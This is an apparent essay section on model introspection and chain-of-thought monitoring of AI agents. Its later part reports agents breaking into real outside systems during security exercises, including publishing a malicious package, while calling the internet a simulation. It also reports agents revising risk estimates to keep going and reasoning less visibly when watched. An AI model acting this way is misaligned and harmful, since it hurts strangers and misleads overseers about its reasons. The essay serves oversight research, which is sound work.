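Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models can report more than a broad tendency. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 imaginary shoppers, such as Macbeth, who was choosing a condo. The options always differed in five attributes, and the researchers gave each shopper a random weight between −100 and 100 for each one. The shopper chose the option with the higher score:

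score = Σ wᵢoᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of attribute i and oᵢ is the option's value on it. Suppose Macbeth gives natural light a weight of 80 and ceiling height a weight of −40, and the condos are otherwise equal (invented figures). A condo with values of 0.5 for light and 1 for height scores 0.5 × 80 − 1 × 40 = 0. A darker one with values of 0.25 and 0 scores 20, so Macbeth takes it. The models saw 50 choices by each shopper but never the weights.

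The models then made 50 new choices for each shopper, and the researchers used these choices to estimate the weights the models had learned. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighed each attribute. These reports correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The untrained models' reports correlated with the same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos cannot explain the result.

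A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights. Some of the shortfall may be measurement error, since 50 choices give only a rough estimate of five weights. The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half the shoppers, which raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved reports about preferences that the models had before the experiment.

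The experiment is the closest equivalent in models to Morris and colleagues' studies of how people weigh attributes, but the models were answering as Macbeth. They may have learned what Macbeth likes and used that knowledge both to choose and to report, just as someone can choose for a friend and describe the friend's tastes. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspect. The choices were also between things like condos and vacations, not gambles.

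### Right about the habit, wrong about the choice

These studies asked about patterns that hold across many choices. A model can describe such a pattern correctly and still give the wrong reason for a particular choice. For example, suppose a model values a 50% chance of $100 at $43 when the gamble is listed first and at $38 when it is listed second (invented figures). Both values are below the gamble's average payoff of $50, so the model would be right to call itself cautious. Offered a sure $40 with the gamble listed second, it takes the $40 and explains that it prefers certainty. Its caution does lower the value it places on any gamble, but the order decided this choice, because the model would have gambled if the gamble had been listed first.

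A model's choice can also depend on random sampling. Suppose a model chooses between a gamble and a sure $40, answers with a single letter, and gambles in 70% of runs on the same prompt. After a run in which it took the $40, it could correctly explain what made the sure amount attractive. But it would be inventing any reason it gave for taking the $40 in that run when it gambles in most others, because only the random draw differed. If the model reasons in writing before it answers, the runs can diverge earlier, and the text may contain a real reason for the difference.

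*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a similar problem with a guessing game. A user tells a model to choose a number secretly and reply only "DONE", then later asks which number it chose. If the experimenter removes all randomness until that question, every game reaches the same state, yet the answers can still differ once randomness returns. The model therefore had not settled on a number for each game. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report as proof of an earlier choice or reason. The question changes the model's input, so the answer reflects a new state.

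### Stated caution and cautious choices

Dhoot and colleagues measured both what models chose and what they said about risk, and found that the two can differ. They used two kinds of method to train four models to be cautious. One used examples from a benchmark of gambles, either worked answers or pairs of better and worse answers. The other used a list of character traits, such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control". One copy of the model had the list in its prompt, and a second copy, which never saw the list, was trained to write more like the first. This training used open-ended decisions, such as whether to leave a secure job for a 20% raise.

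The researchers measured behaviour by how often a model chose the option that suited a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01 over riskier options. To measure stated attitudes, they asked the model whether it would say each of 1,000 statements about risk, such as a preference for government bonds over stocks, and counted the answers that fitted a risk-averse character. The examples columns show the method of training on examples that produced the most cautious choices, and the character columns show the best of twelve written characters, also judged by choices.

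| Model | Choices, untrained | Choices, examples | Choices, character | Statements, untrained | Statements, examples | Statements, character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8% | 88.6% | 90.5% | 51.4% | 52.8% | 99.3% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 9.7% | 65.6% | 85.6% | 51.0% | 66.6% | 99.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.7% | 43.3% | 39.3% | 52.9% | 55.4% | 96.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3% | 69.1% | 53.7% | 72.6% | 71.7% | 72.1% |

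After either kind of training, Gemma-4-31B chose cautiously about nine times in ten, but only training on the written character changed how it described itself. Qwen3.8-27B showed the opposite mismatch. After character training, it answered like a risk-averse character 97% of the time but made the cautious choice only 39% of the time.

The 69.1% figure comes from an incomplete set of responses, because the scoring program could not find a usable answer in more than 5% of them. The results for statements about risk do not have this problem. On other parts of the questionnaire, such as questions about seeking power, Gemma models trained on worked answers often calculated until they ran out of space without choosing an option, so those parts cannot be compared.

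A score near 50% on the statements may mean that the model tends not to claim any risk attitude. Untrained Gemma-4-31B scored about 51% on the risk-averse, risk-neutral and risk-seeking lists, and a model that gave the same answer to every statement would score 50% on each list. Training on examples may have changed the model's choices without changing this default. In a control that supports this explanation, the researchers trained the same model on the character of someone who looks after a small town's mineral collection, with no traits related to risk. Its score on the risk-averse statements rose to 67%, while its cautious choices rose only from 14% to 19%.

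The wording of the character also mattered, but whether it affected statements or choices more depended on the model. Half of the characters described an identity ("I am risk-averse") and half described procedures for particular situations. The identity versions produced more cautious choices on all four models. On Qwen3.8-27B, they produced 34% cautious choices, against 30% for the procedural versions, and scored 95% on the statements, against 66%. On Gemma-4-31B, the gap was larger for choices, at 80% against 57%. The statement scores were 98% and 95%, which left little room for a difference.

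These results seem to conflict with Betley and colleagues' finding that training on choices changes self-descriptions. One possible reason is that many of Dhoot and colleagues' examples included a calculation in a fixed format, so the models may have learned a procedure for that kind of question instead of a general attitude to risk. When Gemma-4-31B could divide a budget freely, the version trained on worked answers typically put 60% into the gamble, although the right amount for its intended caution was typically 13%. It was therefore partly right not to describe itself as cautious. The version with the written character put nothing into any gamble, so it was right to call itself risk-averse, but yes-or-no answers to statements about itself could not show that it was far too cautious.

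### Swapped answers

Unlike questionnaires about attitudes, choice-blindness experiments test whether a chooser recognises a particular choice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) ran such experiments on people who label AI answers and on models that might replace them. AI companies use these labels to train models towards answers that people prefer.

Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that labelled it as their choice, and asked them to justify it. They didn't object to 182 of the 200 swaps, or 91%. As in the pension study, people gave reasons that fitted their original choice (34.5% of all swaps) more often than they invented reasons for the replacement (21%). In another 35.5%, the justification was too vague to classify. Nine people never objected but described the trick in a questionnaire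 afterwards, so people may have noticed some of the 182 swaps without saying so.

Wu then tested fifteen models. Each model chose which of two answers was better and gave its reasons. The experimenter replied as if the model had chosen the other answer and calmly asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false account in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4% to 33%. In another version, where the model's first reply contained its choice but no reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models accepted significantly more false accounts, while six still caught nearly all of them.

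The models that noticed the false account may only have reread the conversation. Their first reply was still in the input, so anyone with the transcript could have spotted the error as easily. Lindsey doesn't count such cases as introspection, because the model can infer the answer from its earlier output. When its reasons were also in the input, DeepSeek-R1 could read the argument it had just made for the other option.

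Accepting the false account is equally hard to interpret. DeepSeek-R1's original choice was still visible in the shorter version, so the model had the information it needed to object. It may have gone along with what the user said. In a separate test, the experimenter described the choice correctly but told the model that the other answer was much better. The thirteen models with usable results gave in at a median rate of 91.4%.

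A test that rules out rereading has to keep the visible text the same and change only the model's internal state. Lindsey planted an out-of-place word, "bread", as Claude Opus 4.1's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. When Lindsey also added a direction for "bread" to the activations before the planted word, the model accepted the word as intentional. Since the text was identical, the model must have drawn on its earlier activations. This ability is unreliable, and in a related experiment the two best models noticed and named an added concept only about 20% of the time. Nobody appears to have tried this test with a planted choice between gambles.

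### Sticking to a visible answer

Seeing an answer presented as its own can also make a model more committed to it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then let it change its answer, sometimes with advice from a fictitious second model. In half of the conditions the first answer was visible, and in the others the letters "xx" replaced it. The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. Without advice, it never changed a visible answer. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the same answer to another model.

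Gemma did not simply copy planted answers. In an easier task, picking the even number from a pair, it changed a wrong answer planted as its own 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for answers it had really given. A planted choice between $40 and a gamble might be harder to reject because, near the switching point, neither option is a mistake the model could detect. Wu likewise found that models accepted false accounts more often when their original preference was weak.

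## What a monitor can learn from an agent's reasons

Most of the experiments described so far repeat a choice many times, but the overseer of an AI agent at work usually sees each decision only once, along with whatever the agent wrote before making it. This overseer is often another AI model, which reviews the agent's actions and the text in which it plans them, as explained in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation. Some of these monitors can block an action before it takes effect, while others search the records afterwards.

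UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among what monitoring can detect. A record of actions may be enough to reveal an unauthorised payment. But distinguishing a mistake from an unsanctioned strategy requires some idea of why the agent acted, and the most obvious source for that is the agent's own reasons.

### Prediction, explanation and silence

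Suppose an agent managing $1,000 writes that it will stake $200 on a gamble because it is $60 short of its target. A monitor could use this text to predict the stake, to explain it, or to rule out other motives.

Prediction requires the least from an agent's reasons. A rationalisation usually ends with the choice it defends, so a monitor can use it to predict that choice even if the rationalisation did not cause it. Whether the choice depends on the written reasons becomes important when the operator wants to change the outcome, for example by deleting the sentence about the target.

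To explain the size of a bet, a monitor needs the agent's report of its reasons to be accurate. If the agent says it bet $200 to reach a target, but really did so because it had bet $200 in the last three rounds, the operator could remove the target and see no improvement. The false explanation would also mislead anyone trying to predict what the agent will do in a new situation.

Concluding that a motive is absent because the text does not mention it is the hardest to justify. Text dependence is not enough, since an influence such as the order of the options can act through the written reasoning without appearing in it. The monitor has to know how often the agent reveals the motive when it has one. If m is the share of decisions in which the motive is present and d is the chance that the text then reveals it, the probability that the motive is present despite the silence is

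P(motive | silence) = m(1 − d) / [m(1 − d) + (1 − m)]

provided that the agent never reports a motive it does not have. Say the motive is present in 10% of decisions. If the text reveals it 95% of the time, silence lowers the probability to about 0.6%. If the text reveals it only 25% of the time, which is how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the planted hints it used, silence lowers the probability only to 7.7%.

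### The case for reading the reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes reading a model's reasoning as a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among its co-authors, so the idea has support at competing companies.

An important argument for monitoring a model's written reasoning is that the model may need it for hard tasks. A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence before it writes something. In a longer calculation, it has to store intermediate results, and it can do this by writing them down and reading them back. If a harmful plan requires a calculation that long, some of it should be visible in the text. The editing experiments support part of this argument, since models depended more on their reasoning when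 they could not answer without it.

The argument covers only the writing a task requires, which may not include the agent's motive. An agent planning a complicated series of bets may have to write down balances and odds, but it never has to write that it is trying to recover a loss. The argument also offers little assurance about gambles simple enough to compare without writing.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, argued in 2025 that unfaithful reasoning can still be informative. A monitor does not always need a complete or accurate account of why an agent acted. Claude 3.5 Haiku's remark that it needed to win $34 more may not have caused its next bet, but the remark would have given an overseer a good reason to look at that bet.

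*Monitoring Monitorability* found that reading a model's reasoning also works better in practice than looking at its actions alone, and that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. It describes leading models as generally but not perfectly monitorable. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* likewise favours monitoring reasoning over actions alone, but warns that changes in training, data or scale could make this less effective.

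### What newer models can do without writing

Evidence of such weakening had appeared by late 2026. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind UK AISI's warning, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make models monitorable are declining, some faster than the team had expected.

One of these properties is the need to write in order to solve hard problems. Researchers measure this by the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds on half of its attempts without a chain of thought. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the figure at roughly three minutes for GPT-5.5 and found that it had doubled about every year since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates 15 to 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, also released in 2026.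 At the earlier growth rate, reaching that range would have taken two to four years. The estimate is uncertain because Astra solved nearly all the tasks. UK AISI found similar results on maths problems, with about 40 minutes for Astra and at most six for earlier models, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技.

These tasks are still much shorter than the jobs agents take on, which can last for hours, so the argument from hard tasks still partly applies to long plans. But an agent could now do a good deal of financial reasoning without showing any of it.

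Another property is how well a model can control what its reasoning contains. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at this, and that control declined with more training after the initial stage or more time to think. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a later OpenAI study, found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control. It also found that models reason better without writing their reasoning down if they have lower perplexity after initial training, meaning they predict text better. Better text prediction is a central aim of that training, so developers can hardly avoid this effect. OpenAI calls control and unwritten reasoning ability imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

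UK AISI found that models can leave things out of their reasoning when told what to omit, but 凤凰网科技 notes that the report has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use. The models also found it hard to keep up the omission over tens of thousands of words. However, OpenAI says in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, a document about the model's safety, that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI also found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Both findings lower d in the formula above, which makes silence less reassuring. Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that monitors miss misbehaviour in tests, including some cases where the reasoning is the main clue.

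The essay *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that reading chains of thought will probably never be easier than it is now, and that OpenAI has no promising backup. Probes have detected early decisions in some kinds of task but not in others, so they are not a ready replacement. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. Monitoring can be useful this year even if it is a poor basis for next year's plans, so the two positions are compatible.

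### Agents that called the internet a simulation

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models were doing security exercises that required them to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. Their prompts said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Nobody stated any odds, but carrying on was a risky choice because it would harm strangers unless the systems were simulated.

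In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its chain of thought, Claude repeatedly described its environment as a simulation. In July, Anthropic took such statements as evidence that its models believed their targets were simulated. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said.

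Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence of a real system. It showed each result from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the surrounding record, and they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. It could evidently interpret the evidence correctly, but rarely did so during the task.

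Anthropic then returned to particular points in the records, changed what the models had seen or written, and reran the models from there many times. If a stated belief was the reason for an action, changing the belief should have changed the action.

| Model and its stated reason | What Anthropic added | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5: the surroundings were simulated | Signs that they were real | Reruns saying the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but about 45% still acted outside the exercise |
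| Mythos 5: the surroundings were simulated | A flat statement that the system was live on the public internet | Reruns continuing by the original route fell to 0% |
| Internal research model: the surroundings were simulated | A sentence in its own reasoning that the situation was real | Reruns that backed off rose from 5.5% to 100% |
| Opus 4.7: the target was part of the exercise | A record of a real, established business | Reruns acting against the target went from about 69% to 67% |
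| Opus 4.7: the target was part of the exercise | A notice forbidding access | Reruns acting against the target fell from about 69% to 23% |

Opus 4.7's stated reason seems to have been a real cause of its behaviour. Further proof that the company was real made no difference, because the model had already written that it was, but a sign that the model lacked permission made a large difference. But it was a bad reason. The model questioned its authorisation in only 1.5% of reruns, and whenever investigators asked who had granted it, the model conceded that it had no authorisation.

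Mythos 5's reason looks more like a justification, because strong evidence changed what the model wrote but not what it did. Yet the outright statement did stop it from publishing the package by the original route, so the idea of a simulation had some influence. Perhaps the model treated that idea as permission for as long as the evidence left it possible, however unlikely.

The model's own recent activity was probably one cause. When investigators reminded Mythos 5 which systems it could touch, it stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder came right before its next step, but in only 40% if it came three steps earlier. Anthropic suspects that momentum from earlier steps also distorted how the model interpreted new evidence.

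The model's stated probabilities also shifted in the direction that favoured continuing. When asked at one point for the chance that its target was real, Mythos 5 answered 5%. When asked why it was going ahead at that level of risk, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less. When investigators asked why it was continuing after it had admitted some possibility of harm, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. If a real attack would do $100,000 of damage (an invented figure), lowering the probability from 5% to 1% would cut the expected loss from $5,000 to $1,000. A monitor that calculated risk from the agent's own probability could therefore get a different result depending on whether anyone had just challenged the agent.

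Anthropic also used tools that turn activations into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, one tool produced descriptions suggesting that the environment was real. Anthropic says this is weak evidence because the tool can invent details. Even an accurate description might not identify what drove the behaviour. A signal that predicted Gemma's bets, for example, did not determine their size. The reruns are also limited because they began partway through the task, so a model may have continued harmful behaviour that was already in the transcript.

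A separate incident during UK AISI's own tests supports the same conclusion. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated that test in simulation. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. They advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model describes the test as a simulation in its reasoning.

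The reasons can mislead a monitor as well as an investigator. When Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 record to one of its monitors, the monitor accepted the claim that the surroundings were simulated and flagged only about 1% of the actions. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. However, the same monitor flagged the research model's behaviour only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it in its reasoning. It would be safer to judge each record twice, with and without the reasoning, and to investigate if either version looks bad.

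### Checking a thousand decisions

Gambles with stated odds allow a further check that does not rely on the agent's opinion of its own conduct. In an invented example, an agent manages $1,000 and makes 1,000 decisions about what to stake. Its operator forbids stakes above $100 and gambles that lose money on average. Twenty decisions are reckless, meaning they break one of these rules or take a risk that the rules should have prevented. The written reasons would alarm a reader in 12 of these decisions, for example by describing a plan to win back losses, but not in the other 8.

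A monitor that reads only the text can catch at most 12 of the 20 reckless decisions. Suppose it catches all 12 but also wrongly flags 49 of the 980 sound decisions. *Monitoring Monitorability* scores monitors by multiplying the share of bad cases they catch by the share of good cases they leave alone, so this monitor scores 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57. A monitor that flagged everything or nothing would score zero. Of the 939 decisions that this monitor passes, 8 are reckless, or about 0.9%, compared with 2% of all decisions. Passing the monitor is therefore some evidence that a decision is sound, but 40% of the reckless decisions also pass.

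Here is one of the eight. The agent stakes $80 on a 30% chance of receiving $240, and writes that the stake is modest and the payout is three times as large. Both statements are true. The expected profit is

0.3 × $240 − $80 = −$8

so the gamble breaks the operator's rule. In another, the agent stakes $400 on a 60% chance of receiving $800 and correctly writes that it should gain $80 on average. The sum is right, but the stake is four times the limit.

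Suppose recomputing the expected value exposes three of the eight and comparing the stake with the limit exposes three others. These two checks would also catch seven of the 12 decisions with alarming reasons.

| Monitor | Reckless decisions caught | Sound decisions flagged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the reasons | 12 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 0.57 |
| Recomputes the value and checks the limit | 13 of 20 | 0 of 980 | 0.65 |
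| Does both | 18 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 0.86 |

The checks raise no false alarms here because breaking a rule counts as reckless by definition. A monitor that also reads the agent's reasons catches five reckless decisions that the checks miss, such as a permitted bet that the agent describes as the first step in doubling its stake after every loss.

Both methods miss two reckless decisions. In one, the operator's records contain outdated odds, so the recomputed value is as wrong as the agent's. The other is the last of several $90 stakes on the same event. Each stake is within the limit, and only a cap on the total would reveal the problem.

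A monitor can check written arithmetic whether or not it caused the choice. If the agent writes that 0.3 × $240 is $90, the monitor can find the mistake even if the agent would have placed the bet without the calculation. A correct calculation shows that the gamble is favourable on average, but not that the agent took it for that reason. An agent that takes a gamble because it was listed first will still pass the check whenever that gamble is favourable.

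The monitor should do its own calculation, using the odds and payoffs from the original offer rather than the agent's text. If the offer gives a 30% chance and the agent writes 50%, the agent may multiply correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. An independent calculation would also still work if future models write less, because it doesn't use the agent's reasoning.

Expected value is a crude standard for a cautious operator. With the risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01 used earlier, a 60% chance of doubling a stake is worth taking only for stakes up to about $41. A $100 stake is within the operator's limit and gains $20 on average, but its certainty equivalent is about −$27. The operator could have the monitor compute the certainty equivalent instead. The monitor would then also avoid treating all insurance as reckless, since insurance usually loses money on average but can still be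 worth buying.

Anthropic's incidents involved no odds that a monitor could recompute, but a fixed list of permitted systems could have served the same purpose as the stake limit. None of the four prompts specified which systems were in scope. With such a list, a monitor could have checked each target without considering whether the agent thought the internet was real.
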